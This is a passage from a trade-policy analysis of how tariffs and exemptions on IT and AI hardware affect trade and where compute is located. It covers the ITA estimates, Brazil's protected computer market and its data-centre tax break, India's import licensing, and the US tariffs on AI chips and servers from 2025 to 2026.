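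The remaining option is to compare products within the same country, which is possible because the ITA covered only about half of all IT products. Anderson and Mohs note that the products left out included video cameras, some photocopiers and television sets with picture tubes. One can test, for example, whether Viet Nam's computer imports rose relative to its video camera imports after it joined by more than they did elsewhere. Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan and Henn make this kind of comparison for 1996 to 2012. They compare 106 covered product lines first with 116 uncovered lines of IT goods, and then with a much broader group of machinery, vehicles and instruments.

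### Four effects

They find four separate effects, which they call layers. The first comes from cutting a duty part of the way and the second from cutting it to zero. The third and fourth are the effects of joining the ITA on imports and on exports, beyond the effect of lower duties. These last two are clear only for countries they call passive signatories, which joined because they had to. Thirteen of these accepted the ITA as part of joining the WTO, and the others did so while joining the European Union or negotiating a trade agreement with the United States.

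| Effect | All goods | Parts | Finished goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each percentage point off the duty, on imports | +0.7% | +0.8% | unclear |
| Duty reaches zero, on imports | +6 to 13% | +14 to 18% | +5% at most |
| Joining the ITA, on passive signatories' imports | +7 to 14% | +26 to 60% | unclear |
| Joining the ITA, on passive signatories' exports | +17 to 23% | unclear | +26 to 40% |

The ranges come from the two comparison groups. The first row uses only the broad machinery group, because the comparison with other IT goods gave no clear result.

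The estimates imply that eliminating a duty raises imports much more than cutting it to a low rate. The coefficients for the machinery group are −0.687 for the duty and 0.121 for reaching zero. If a country imports $100 million of a component each year at a 5 percent duty, cutting the duty to 1 percent would raise imports to about $102.7 million. Cutting it to zero would raise them to about $116.7 million (100 × exp(0.687 × ln 1.05 + 0.121)), so removing the last percentage point adds about five times as much as removing the first four. The coefficients from the narrower comparison with other IT goods give about $107.9 million for a cut to zero.

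Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan and Henn attribute the jump to customs inspections. Customs computers choose which shipments to open according to the risk of fraud. At a zero duty the importer gains nothing by understating the price, or by lying about the country of origin to get a preferential rate. Officers therefore inspect less often, and the goods arrive sooner. This matters most for parts, which may cross several borders before they end up in a finished product. (Governments that want customs officers to look for controlled chips may be less pleased with the result.)

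An earlier draft of Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan and Henn's *Peeling Away the Layers* gives two reasons the saving might be small. Many countries still assess value-added tax at the border, and officials may ask for proof that a product is on the duty-free list.

Joining the ITA affects trade by giving companies reason to trust that tariffs will stay at zero. *The impact of the trade liberalization brought by the ITA* (WTO, 2012) explains that members cut both their applied and their bound rates to zero. A trading partner can take a member that breaks this promise to the WTO's dispute procedure. A company deciding where to put an assembly plant needs imported parts for many years, so the promise may matter more to it than the current rate. The pattern in the table fits this account, since passive signatories began to import many more parts and export many more finished machines.

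Countries that had sought membership saw no such rise in their exports, probably because most already had large electronics industries. But the US International Trade Commission, in a 2016 study that ITIF quotes, estimated that the ITA had raised American exports of covered products to other members by 56.7 percent by 2010. The Commission looked at what American sellers gained when other countries opened their markets, while Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan and Henn measured how a country's own membership affected its exports.

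### How firm these estimates are

Most members chose to join, and a government with a growing electronics industry has more reason to do so. The industry's growth might therefore explain membership, rather than result from it. The passive signatories are the best evidence against this explanation. China's industry, for example, was sceptical about the ITA when President Jiang Zemin unexpectedly announced in 1997 that the country would join, largely to improve relations with the United States and speed up its entry into the WTO. None of the passive signatories had any say in which products the agreement covered.

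When Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan and Henn exclude the countries that sought membership, the effect of tariffs reaching zero is slightly larger, at 11 to 17 percent. Exports of the passive signatories still rise by 19 to 33 percent. The gain in their imports is less certain, at 9 percent when compared with other IT goods and about 1 percent when compared with machinery, although their imports of parts still rise strongly.

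Countries that joined the ITA under pressure usually made many other changes at the same time. China's entry into the WTO guaranteed its exporters normal tariff treatment abroad, and Anderson and Mohs describe a surge of foreign investment afterwards. Hungary and Slovenia were about to enter the EU. The controls remove the effect of reforms that helped the whole economy equally, but not of reforms that helped computer makers in particular. If foreign companies came for cheap labour and secure access to export markets, and happened to make mostly products the ITA covers, the estimated effect of the ITA includes some factories they would have built without it.

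The 13 percent gain in imports from eliminating the duty needs the most caution because it averages IT goods and ordinary machinery together. When Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan and Henn let the effect differ between the two, eliminating the duty raises imports of covered IT goods by only about 3 percent and imports of everything else by 13 to 16 percent. Imports of covered parts still rise by 9 to 10 percent, but imports of finished covered goods, if anything, fall. The overall gain also shrinks to between 1 and 3 percent when they drop all the cases in which one country bought none of a product from another. This suggests that much of the gain came from importers starting to buy products from countries they had not bought them from before.

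The rise in passive signatories' exports of finished goods is more robust. It is around a quarter or more in most versions of the calculation, and somewhat smaller in some that exclude China.

Assembly also inflates every figure for the value of trade. A chip worth $30,000 that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia, then to Brazil inside a server, appears twice in world exports. In totals that add exports and imports, such as the $4.0 trillion above, it appears four times. Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan and Henn would have preferred data on the value added in each country, but none exist at the level of detail they need. Their comparison groups partly correct for this, since other electronics also cross several borders. But if the ITA led companies to split production among more countries, some of the measured gain comes from the same hardware passing through customs more often.

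### Which countries gained exports

Not every passive signatory became an exporter, and the two versions of *Peeling Away the Layers* give different reasons. In Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan and Henn's earlier draft, countries with more schooling, less corruption and stronger legal institutions gained most. The passive signatories with the most schooling raised their exports by about 24 percent, while those with the least schooling and countries with weak institutions gained nothing. ITIF repeats this finding in its case for expanding the ITA.

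The 2018 version reverses the result on education, using a better statistical method that keeps the cases of zero trade. Exports now rise by about 17 percent in the countries with the least schooling and 8 percent in those with the most. Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan and Henn attribute this to the movement of final assembly, which in those years needed many workers with little training. Less corruption still helps, though less than before, and the rule of law makes almost no difference.

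Distance matters in both versions. In 2018 the gain is about 20 percent for the countries closest to the large importing markets. For the most remote quarter, it is about half that and not distinguishable from zero. This fits the export growth that Anderson and Mohs report for Hungary, Slovakia, Poland and the Czech Republic, all near Western Europe. A distant country that joins the ITA to attract server assembly should expect a smaller gain.

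### From estimates to forecasts

Governments considering the ITA today more often see forecasts of growth than estimates of past trade, though ITIF publishes both. An estimate compares what happened after a change with what happened where nothing changed, while a forecast is calculated from assumptions about how people will respond.

ITIF made one of the few attempts to measure the effect of the 2015 expansion. It compares the share of IT goods in each country's trade, controlling for income per person and for fixed differences between countries and years. It estimates that after the expansion, the IT share of imports was 7.2 percentage points higher in member countries, and the IT share of exports was 3.1 points higher. For the original ITA, the figures are 5.4 points for imports and 11.7 for exports.

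The figures for the expansion are hard to trust. They rest on about 600 observations (one per country per year), apparently all from 2016 or later, when nearly all members had already signed. Because the method controls for each country's fixed characteristics, it can estimate the effect only from countries that change status, and hardly any did. The tariff cuts also began only in July 2016, and the data end by 2019. Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan and Henn expected the expansion to have a substantial effect, but their data stop in 2012.

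ITIF's growth forecasts are projections. The chain has three steps:

1. Removing a duty works like a price cut, and each 1 percent off the price leads a country to buy 1.3 percent more IT equipment.
2. The additional purchases add to the country's stock of IT equipment.
3. Each 1 percent added to this stock raises GDP by 0.06 percent.

Pakistan's average duty on all the goods in the two existing agreements and the proposed third round, for example, was 8.8 percent, so removing it would raise purchases by about 11 percent. That is a plausible guess, since it falls between the roughly 20 percent implied by the main coefficients from Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan and Henn and the roughly 3 percent implied by their coefficients for covered IT goods alone.

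If Pakistan's stock of equipment eventually grew by the same 11 percent, GDP would be about 0.7 percent higher. ITIF projects a gain of 3.8 percent after ten years. Its figure seems to be higher because the model adds a new gain each year, starting with 0.42 percent in the first, as though a single tariff cut kept accelerating the growth of the stock. The projections also vary considerably. In one ITIF calculation, a third round of about 250 products adds 3.2 percent to Pakistan's GDP, while in another a longer list adds only 2.0 percent.

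The 0.06 percent figure has better support. It comes from a review of many econometric studies, and Ezell (2026), who made ITIF's case to the House Ways and Means Committee in March, also relies on it. ITIF acknowledges that some economists doubt the figure holds in poor countries, which may lack the skills or institutions to use the equipment well. But it cites the economist Thomas Niebel, who found no significant difference between developing, emerging and developed countries in data from 1995 to 2010. The figure applies to IT equipment that is installed and in use, which trade data don't record.

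### Imports and use

Import figures can overstate how much hardware a country uses, because much of it is later exported. Hong Kong was the third-largest importer of covered goods in 2008, at $184 billion, but it re-exported most of them. The passive signatories' additional imports were mainly parts, which their factories turned into machines for export. Imports can also understate use, since a country that begins to assemble its own computers may import fewer finished ones while its offices and schools buy more. The estimates for finished goods, which come closest to what a hospital or a bank buys, are the weakest in the table. The ITA evidence is therefore stronger support for the claim that open trade brings assembly work than for the claim that it increases computer use.

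Studies of computer adoption start instead with the countries that had many computers and look for what they had in common. In *Cross-Country Technology Diffusion* (2001), Francesco Caselli and Wilbur John Coleman studied a large group of countries from 1970 to 1990. Investment in computers was higher in countries with better-educated workers, more trade in manufactured goods with rich economies, high overall investment, secure property rights and a small farm sector.

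This seems to support the open-trade view, but Caselli and Coleman had no count of machines in use, so they measured adoption by imports of computing equipment. That was sensible when few countries made any. But a country that imports many manufactured goods is likely to import its computers too, so part of the link with trade may come from this measure.

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2004), in *Cross-Country Technology Adoption*, followed more than twenty technologies, from textile machinery to computers, in 23 rich economies over two centuries. They also found that openness to trade sped up adoption, along with education, the type of government and earlier use of the technology being replaced.

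Menzie Chinn and Robert Fairlie (2007), in *The Determinants of the Global Digital Divide*, measured use more directly by comparing the number of personal computers per person in 161 countries from 1999 to 2001, just as the first ITA members finished cutting their duties. Differences in income explained most of the gap between countries. Telephone lines and the quality of regulation came next, and schooling and electricity consumption also mattered. Openness to trade had no clear effect after they controlled for the other factors.

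These studies are only indirect evidence about duties, because they measure openness by how much a country trades, and a small, rich country can trade a great deal whatever its tariffs. Still, if removing duties of a few percent had been a major reason why some countries had more computers, we would expect the most direct count to show some sign of it. Low duties probably helped mainly the countries that already had the income, skills and wiring.

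The inspection effect should be smaller for AI racks than for the computers in these studies. If a $3 million rack loses its value evenly over five years, a week's delay at customs costs the owner about $11,500, which is less than half a percent of the price. A 5 percent duty on the same rack costs $150,000. While chips are scarce, a lower duty can't increase supply much in the short run, though it may change which buyers get them.

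A lasting promise to keep duties at zero should be worth more to data-centre companies than it was to offices buying desktop computers in 2000. An office could put off replacing its computers if a duty came back, but a data-centre company has to buy new racks every few years.

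## What import protection and selective exemptions did for users and local makers

Members of the ITA promised to keep their duties on computers at zero. Brazil never joined, and from the late 1970s until the early 1990s it had reserved its market for small computers for Brazilian companies. That policy provides some of the best evidence on whether protection builds capability in computer hardware.

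### Brazil's reserved market

The military government began the policy in 1977 to gain technological independence. Foreign companies such as IBM could still build mainframes in Brazil but could not make microcomputers there, according to Luzio and Greenstein's *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry* (1993), an economics working paper. Local companies made microcomputers by copying American designs, first small home machines and later the IBM PC. They sold 614 microcomputers in 1980 and about 157,000 in 1985.

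Some scholars saw this as a success. Langer, in *Generations of Scientists and Engineers*, counted Brazil among the world's major manufacturers of microcomputers. Beck, in *Computer bargaining in Mexico and Brazil 1970-1990*, credited Brazilian officials with drawing local banks and industrial groups into the business, building technical skill and limiting the influence of foreign computer companies for more than a decade.

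Luzio and Greenstein wanted to know how good the machines were for the money. They collected 2,461 prices for 513 Brazilian models from lists that the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* printed between 1984 and 1992. Computers improved so fast that a simple average of prices would mean little, so they used a hedonic method, which estimates how much each feature adds to the price:

ln(price) = α + β × features + γ × quarter + φ × age of the model

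The features include memory, disk capacity and type of processor. The coefficient on memory is 0.361, so a machine with twice the memory cost about 28 percent more. The γ terms track the price of a machine of constant quality, which fell by about 4.6 percent a quarter until 1990, a sign that Brazilian makers were learning.

Brazilian computer makers did not catch up with the United States. Luzio and Greenstein used US price estimates to value the average Brazilian machine of 1984 and found that it would have cost about half as much in the United States. They estimated that, over the whole period, Brazilian machines cost 70 to 100 percent more than American ones and were three to five years behind technically. Buyers in Brazil in 1985 got roughly the value for money that Americans had got in mid-1981.

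The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The working paper's yearly price ratios imply that the premium shrank from 87 percent in 1984 to 27 percent in 1988, which is hard to reconcile with a lag of several years. If world prices were falling by a fifth each year, a 27 percent premium would equal a delay of about one year. The government also froze the exchange rate for parts of 1986 and 1989, which distorts any dollar comparison.

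To estimate what protection cost the users, Luzio and Greenstein used this formula:

loss = k × S × (1 + k × ε ÷ 2)

Buyers spent $126.5 million on Brazilian microcomputers in 1984. Importing the same machines would have saved them 46.6 percent of the price, or about $59 million. They would also have gained about $21 million from buying more machines at the lower price, assuming a price elasticity of demand of 1.5. For 1984 to 1988, the two losses total $716 million, or 33 percent of spending.

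The journal version, published two years later (Luzio and Greenstein 1995), lowered the estimate to nearly 20 percent, which is the safer figure. It still excludes what banks and factories lost by computerising late, though part of the users' loss went to Brazilian computer makers as higher prices.

The burden fell mainly on large companies and ministries. Inspectors could easily raid them, so they bought Brazilian machines, while most individuals bought smuggled ones. By one estimate, smugglers had 65 percent of the PC market by 1991. Buyers of AI racks are also mostly large organisations, so most of them would find it hard to avoid a duty on racks.

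Brazil also protected parts makers by requiring computer makers to use local suppliers, whose transistors, capacitors and picture tubes cost two to five times the world price. If parts make up $60 of a computer that sells for $100 abroad, and they cost twice as much in Brazil, the computer costs $160 there even when the assembler is as efficient as any abroad.

President Fernando Collor, who took office in 1990, promised to remove protection by the end of 1992. Prices of comparable machines then fell by about 15 percent a quarter. Several companies declined steeply, and many engineers lost their jobs. Most of those who stayed became sales representatives for joint ventures with foreign companies. Protection had produced assembly and some engineering skill, but few makers that could survive without it. In *The effect of industrial policies on the electronic sector in Brazil*, Batista (2010)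 compares Brazil's exports with those of other emerging economies and describes the country's reputation in this kind of industrial policy as "dreadful".

### Brazil's duties today

Brazil has replaced the ban with ordinary tariffs, but they are still high. The OECD puts the average duty in 2018 at about 10 percent on parts and 12.5 percent on equipment, compared with world averages of 5.7 and 5.3 percent. More than 90 percent of the IT goods Brazil imports are parts or equipment for other businesses.

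The gap between the duties on computers (12.3 percent) and on chips (1.6 percent) protects assemblers more than either figure suggests. Suppose a server sells for $100 on the world market, and its chips account for $85 of that. An assembler in Brazil pays $86.36 for the chips and can charge up to $112.30 before its customers would do better to import. That leaves $25.94 for work that earns $15 elsewhere, or 73 percent more. Economists call this the effective rate of protection:

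effective rate = (duty on product − a × duty on parts) ÷ (1 − a)

Here *a* is the share of parts in the world price. A company that made the chips in Brazil would get only 1.6 percent protection on them. The tariff therefore gives companies a strong incentive to do the last step in Brazil and almost none to do the harder steps.

The OECD has simulated what would happen if Brazil and Argentina joined the original ITA. The average duty on electronic equipment would fall from 12 to 6 percent, and GDP would rise by 0.17 percent in Brazil and 0.05 percent in Argentina. Farming, transport equipment and business services would expand, while the electronics industry would shrink. These gains are far smaller than those ITIF forecasts for India or Kenya, partly because the OECD's model holds total capital and labour fixed. The model also groups products into broad industries, so it cannot isolate the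 effect of cheaper AI servers.

Patents are a more direct sign of capability. A 2012 WTO study cited by the OECD found that developing countries that joined the ITA increased their IT-related innovation relative to other fields, while countries that stayed out, including Brazil, did not. Countries with growing IT industries may have been more eager to join, but the result still fits poorly with the claim that protection teaches companies to innovate.

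### Relief for goods nobody makes locally

Brazil's *ex-tarifário* scheme temporarily lowers the duty on machinery and IT goods with no Brazilian-made equivalent. Gecex, the executive committee of the government's foreign trade chamber, issued the current rules (Gecex, 2023) and later gathered the duty-free IT and telecommunications goods into one list (Gecex, 2025).

An importer that wants a product on the list sends the government a technical description and explains what investment the product is for. Officials publish the request, and Brazilian manufacturers can object by showing that they make something equivalent. The committee then decides.

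A Brazilian tariff exemption covers only hardware that matches its description. In a December 2023 resolution, Gecex (2023) described data-centre accelerators as boards with no video output, designed mainly for high-performance servers, that connect through NVLink or PCIe 3.0 or later. Another entry covers only cryptocurrency-mining servers that exceed 200 trillion hashes a second and stay under a set energy limit. When a new generation of hardware falls outside such a description, the importer has to apply again.

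Waiting for an exemption can use up most of its benefit. A $3 million rack that loses its value evenly over five years loses $300,000 in six months, while a 12 percent duty on it comes to $360,000. A buyer whose rack is already in a warehouse may do better to pay the duty.

The cost of applying also favours large buyers, because it hardly depends on the size of the order. If preparing and defending an application cost $40,000, a software company buying one $300,000 server would spend more than the $36,000 it would save. A cloud company ordering a hundred racks would save $36 million. Small buyers benefit when a large buyer's application succeeds, since a listing covers the product whoever imports it. But the large buyer chooses which products to apply for, and it has little reason to pick the cheaper servers that a laboratory or start-up would buy.

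Brazilian universities have another route, which small companies lack. A 1990 law exempts accredited research bodies from import duty on research equipment, up to a yearly national limit, whether or not equivalents are made locally.

### The data-centre tax break

In 2025 the government proposed Redata, a more generous scheme for data centres. It began as a provisional measure, a decree that lapses unless Congress approves it in time, and Congress never voted on it. The government's leader in the lower house reintroduced it as a bill, which the Senate passed on 1 September 2026 and President Lula signed on 15 September (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 278, de 2026*, 2026).

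Brazil's REDATA scheme suspends import duty and three federal taxes on equipment for approved data centres, and the suspension can become permanent once the company has met its obligations. The duty suspension covers only equipment with no Brazilian equivalent, as under the older scheme. It lasts five years, but the three tax suspensions end on 31 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Brazil Sets Dec. 31, 2026, Cutoff for Three REDATA Tax Suspensions* (2026).

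In return, companies must run entirely on renewable or low-emission electricity and invest 2 percent of the value of the equipment in Brazilian research and development. They must also offer at least 10 percent of the new capacity to customers in Brazil, to research institutions or to the state. A company that installs 1,000 racks could therefore sell the output of 900 abroad. It could sell the output of all 1,000 abroad if it invested a further 10 percent of the equipment's value in research, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Nova lei cria incentivo fiscal para instalação de datacenters no Brasil*. Redata may well bring a lot of compute into the country without making much of it available to Brazilians.

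Companies in Simples Nacional, the simplified tax system for small businesses, cannot join. They may still benefit by renting capacity from a data centre that has joined.

On 24 November 2026, no company could use the scheme yet, according to The Brazilian Report's *Brazil's data center tax break is stuck in Brasília* (2026). The government still had to issue the decree that puts the law into effect and was waiting for Lula to settle a question about natural gas. Jornal de Brasília's *Discussão sobre gás natural atrasa benefícios fiscais para data centers* (2026) attributes the delay to a disagreement between ministries over energy sources.

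The delay is expensive for investors because the government had expected to forgo about 5.2 billion reais in tax in 2026 and only 1 billion in each of the next two years, according to Senado Federal's *Sancionada lei de incentivo para a instalação de data centers* (2026). Even if the decree comes in December, hardly any company will have time to qualify and bring in its servers before the three larger suspensions expire.

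The states are considering cutting their own sales tax, the ICMS, by up to 90 percent on data-centre equipment. The IT industry association Brasscom presents this cut as the natural complement to Redata in its *Carta Aberta ReData* (2026). The council of state finance officials postponed its decision on 4 September (Queiroz, *Redata não encerra guerra dos equipamentos*, 2026).

Brazilian equipment makers do not want the states to favour imports that compete with their own products. Much of the argument concerned one customs code, 8471.49.00, which covers data-processing machines presented as complete systems. Relief for such a broad code could let in whole systems whose parts Brazilian companies also make. Brasscom then offered a list of 25 codes that left out 8471.49.00, but by 8 September the manufacturers' association, Abinee, had not publicly endorsed the list, according to Queiroz (2026),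 in *Nova relação com 25 NCMs pode evitar conflito*.

A data-centre company planning a purchase in Brazil faces an import duty, a federal scheme that has not started and a state tax that may fall. If the purchase needs a US export licence, no Brazilian exemption can replace it.

### India opens, then restricts

India began with the opposite policy, joining the ITA in 1997 and reducing its high duties on computers to zero. It later became a leading exporter of software but not of computers. Two critics cited by the OECD doubt that the agreement helped much. Kallummal argues that it made India more dependent on imported hardware and was not critical to the software industry's success. Joseph points out that world trade in the covered goods grew faster before the agreement than after it, and that four countries supplied a growing share of exports. Both rely on descriptive statistics, so they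 cannot show how India would have fared outside the agreement. But cheap imported computers clearly did not create an Indian computer industry by themselves.

In 2017 and 2018 India raised its duty on mobile phones from zero to 20 percent, arguing that its commitments under the Information Technology Agreement did not cover modern phones. WTO panels disagreed in 2023. Within a few years of the increase, factories in India were assembling nearly all the phones sold there and exporting many more.

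India had far more success with phones than Brazil had with computers, but the tariff was not the only reason. From 2020 the Indian government paid large phone makers a percentage of their additional sales, and companies such as Apple wanted to rely less on China. The factories still imported most of the valuable parts, including processors, memory and displays. Critics such as Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, argued that the export figures obscured the growing cost of imported components. In 2024 the government cut the duties on phones and many of their parts, partly to help exporters compete.

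India could not use the same method for laptops and servers without clearly breaking its ITA commitment, so it turned to licensing. In August 2023 it announced that importers of laptops, tablets, small desktop computers and servers would need a licence. It postponed the rule a day later after industry protests, then replaced it with an online system of import authorisations. The same rule covered AI servers under heading 8471 and office laptops.

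Officials approved nearly all the first requests, which covered many billions of dollars' worth of equipment, so the early trade figures cannot show how a strict limit would affect prices. The system mainly lets the government threaten to restrict imports later. Companies deciding where to assemble servers have to take that threat seriously, especially as India also subsidises local production through a programme worth 170 billion rupees (about $2 billion).

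The 2023 notice also let importers bring in up to 20 machines per consignment without a licence for research, testing or repair. Using this exemption is far simpler than proving that no Indian company makes an equivalent, and it suits a laboratory better than a cloud company.

India's recent measures for AI rely more on subsidies and tax relief than on import rules. Under the IndiaAI Mission, approved in 2024, the government pays up to 40 percent of the price of computing time for eligible start-ups, researchers and public bodies. Its February 2026 budget also proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that serve customers around the world from Indian data centres. The mission helps users who could not import a rack of servers themselves, while the tax holiday, like Redata, mostly benefits large operators.

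### Low duties and high ceilings in poorer countries

Kenya taxes servers lightly. It has hardly any computer makers to protect, and its customs union, the East African Community, sets the common duty on computers at zero. Importers still pay small levies for import declarations and railway development, and 16 percent value-added tax. A buyer that cannot reclaim the value-added tax may pay about a fifth more than the price at the border.

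Kenya has not joined the ITA and has bound few of its industrial tariffs at the WTO, so it and its neighbours could change its zero rate. Importers in Brazil can be fairly sure of the duty but much less sure of the exemption.

The WTO's figures for low-income countries fit this pattern of low rates without firm promises. These countries charge an average duty of about 7 percent on the raw materials for AI hardware, though their bound rates, the ceilings often mistaken for what importers pay, go up to 45 percent. High ceilings may put off long-term investors, but they do little to explain why these countries have little compute today.

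The WTO counted nearly four times as many licences, quotas and bans on AI-related goods in 2024 as in 2012. India's laptop rule shows why such measures appeal to governments that have promised zero tariffs, and why an average tariff can understate protection.

The WTO's AI Trade Policy Openness Index covers more than tariffs, but a single score cannot show whether a tariff on servers helped or hurt local makers. Rich countries also tend to have both low tariffs and plenty of compute, possibly for largely unrelated reasons.

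The WTO has also simulated how much AI might add to incomes by 2040. Lower-income economies would gain 8 percent if they fail to catch up technologically, while high-income economies would gain 14 percent. If the poorer group closes half of the gap in digital infrastructure and adopts AI more widely, its gain would rise to 15 percent. Tariffs matter here mainly by adding to the price of infrastructure.

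### More time, and the example of China

More years of the same policy would probably not have closed Brazil's technical lag. Defenders of protection can argue that Brazil gave up too early, since South Korea and Taiwan took decades to build their chip industries and a maker of AI chips may need at least as long. Their argument has some force, because Brazilian computers were improving quickly when the policy ended. But by Luzio and Greenstein's estimates, the lag grew between 1984 and 1990. Users would also have kept paying for outdated machines, and each year's delay made a machine much worse.

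China is the stronger example. Brazil in the 1980s made its computer companies buy expensive local parts, but China has charged no duty on most chips and computers since it joined the ITA. It also exempts many chipmakers from import duty on materials and equipment they cannot get at home, under rules that run until the end of 2030. In the early 2000s it refunded much of the value-added tax on chips made in China, which worked like a tariff on foreign ones, until the United States complained to the WTO and China agreed to stop. Since then it has supported its chipmakers mainly through subsidies, state investment funds and government purchasing.

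China's exemptions go to chipmakers, which rewards companies for moving into harder work, while Brazil's present duties mostly reward the final assembly of imported chips. To follow China, Brazil would have to support chip design or packaging directly, because its 1.6 percent duty on chips does very little for either.

Other countries would find the rest of China's approach much harder to copy. American export controls protect Chinese makers of AI chips more than any tariff could, because their customers often cannot legally buy the foreign product at any price. Those makers can also sell to some of the world's largest internet companies. By contrast, Brazil's protected manufacturers spread their engineering costs over the roughly 99,000 microcomputers they sold in 1990, all of them in Brazil.

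## Whether tariffs change where AI data centres are built: the US case

Brazil taxes imported computers so that companies will assemble them in Brazil. The United States also wants factories to move home, and in 2025 it raised its tariffs to their highest average level since the 1930s, but it has exempted nearly all AI servers. Tariffs have a strong effect on where compute goes if companies build AI data centres in the United States only because of these exemptions, but if they would have built there anyway, the exemptions have mostly saved them money.

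### How servers stayed out of the tariffs

On 2 April 2025, President Trump used the 1977 International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to put a tariff of at least 10 percent on goods from nearly every country. His order exempted "semiconductors" without defining them. Nine days later, the White House's *Clarification of Exceptions Under Executive Order 14257* defined them to include whole computers (heading 8471), computer parts such as boards carrying AI chips (8473.30), network switches and chipmaking machines. Importers who had already paid the tariff on these goods got refunds. The exemption did not cover the transformers, batteries and cooling equipment that a data centre also needs.

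*The Tariff Exemption Behind the AI Boom*, an essay from 2025, estimates that this exclusion had already saved importers of large computers and computer parts $8.9 billion in duty at the basic 10 percent rate, or $19.2 billion at the higher rates set for individual countries. Together these figures imply an average country rate of about 22 percent, which would have come to roughly $65 billion a year on imports of about $300 billion. The essay's conclusion that the AI boom would have been impossible with such tariffs seems too strong. Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone planned to spend over $350 billion on AI data centres in 2025, according to *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States’ $3 Trillion AI Buildout*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They could have paid a $65 billion tax, though it would have hurt them.

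On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The law lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency, but the Court held that this does not include the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress (Paul, Weiss, *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*). The ruling ended the reciprocal tariffs, so the 2025 exclusion was no longer needed.

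The administration turned to Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows a temporary tariff for up to 150 days. In May the US Court of International Trade declared the new 10 percent tariff unlawful, according to *US Multilateral Trade and Policy Developments* (2026), a monthly report from Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO. The tariff was due to expire on 24 July in any case. In *The New Section 301 Tariff Regime*, the American Action Forum, another Washington think tank, expected most future tariffs to be based on Section 301, the law against unfair foreign trade practices. Section 301 requires an investigation and a public comment period, so a president can't change the rates from one week to the next as Trump did under IEEPA.

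The United States imposed its 25 percent duty on AI chips in January 2026 under Section 232, a national security law, so the Supreme Court's ruling does not affect it.

### What the January duty reaches

The January duty applies only to products containing a chip in one of two narrow bands. The White House set them by total processing performance (TPP) and by memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory:

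| Band | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Chip it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 | Nvidia H200 |
| Upper | 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 | AMD MI325X |

The duty does not cover Nvidia's older H100, because its memory is too slow, or the company's newer Blackwell chips, because they are too powerful. The performance bands are so narrow because the duty is apparently aimed at chips bound for China.

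The United States imported $143.2 billion worth of computer processing units in the first half of 2026 almost free of this duty, according to Hsiao (2026), *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES. At 25 percent, the duty on all of them would have been about $36 billion. Hsiao attributes this to the exemption for American data centres, but most of these machines probably contained Blackwell or other chips outside the two bands, so no duty would have been due on them even without the exemption. The exemption has therefore had less effect so far than its reputation suggests. It would matter far more if the government widened the duty and kept the exemption.

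### The wider tariffs under discussion

The January proclamation described a second phase with broader tariffs on chips. *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* (2026), published by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent the day after the proclamation, noted that it was unclear whether the exemptions would survive the second phase. The Commerce Department's report on data-centre chips was due by 1 July but had not appeared by late August, according to Stan's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (2026).

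On 27 August, Politico reported that the administration was considering tariffs on products containing chips, including laptops, games consoles and data-centre servers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured letting each company import chips duty-free up to a quota based on the amount it had committed to produce in the United States. Tom's Hardware's summary of the report, *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*, adds that Commerce officials had said privately that the January exemptions might not carry over. In September Lutnick said publicly that a broad chip tariff was coming and that companies committing to American manufacturing would be exempt (Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). In late October the data-centre exemption was still under review.

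The Section 301 tariffs have moved faster. On 25 November, USTR (2026) announced that 14 economies had policies that create excess manufacturing capacity and burden American commerce, and proposed a tariff on each. Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026) lists these rates:

| Economy | Proposed rate | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Viet Nam | 35% | 20% with a trade agreement |
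| India | 25% | 17% with a trade agreement |
| Singapore | 20% | 10% with a trade agreement |
| China | 20% on most goods | up to 40% if talks fail |
| Bangladesh, Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand | 18% | |
| EU, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan | 15%, including the normal duty | up to 25% for Taiwan |
| Mexico, Norway | no finding yet | |

The higher Chinese figure comes from *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU* (Stan, 2026), and the higher Taiwanese one from *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免* (羅, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the details for Taiwan. None of these tariffs was in effect on 3 December. Written comments are due by 5 January 2027, hearings on Taiwan start on 25 January, and USTR has not said when it will decide.

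USTR's notice on Taiwan excludes nearly all the computing hardware in an AI data centre. Almost all of heading 8471 is exempt, along with circuit boards, data switches, processors and memory. Chips already covered by Section 232 are also outside the proposal. According to 羅, the exempt list is for raw materials, goods whose taxation could harm the whole economy and goods that Americans can't easily buy elsewhere. USTR had found the effects of Taiwan's industrial policy especially clear in electronics, semiconductors and communications, yet it left out most of Taiwan's exports in those industries.

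Among power and cooling parts, computer power supplies, lithium batteries, fans and heat exchangers are exempt only if they are for civil aircraft. A complete rack from Taiwan can enter duty-free with these parts inside, but the same parts face a 15 percent duty if they arrive separately.

That rewards companies for assembling racks outside the United States. Suppose a rack sells for $3 million and its parts cost $2.85 million, including $100,000 of power and cooling parts from Taiwan. An assembler in Texas earns $150,000 for the work. The tariff would add $15,000 to its costs, a tenth of those earnings, while a competitor in Taiwan would lose nothing. The Texan assembler's effective rate of protection, the measure used for Brazil above, would be minus 10 percent.

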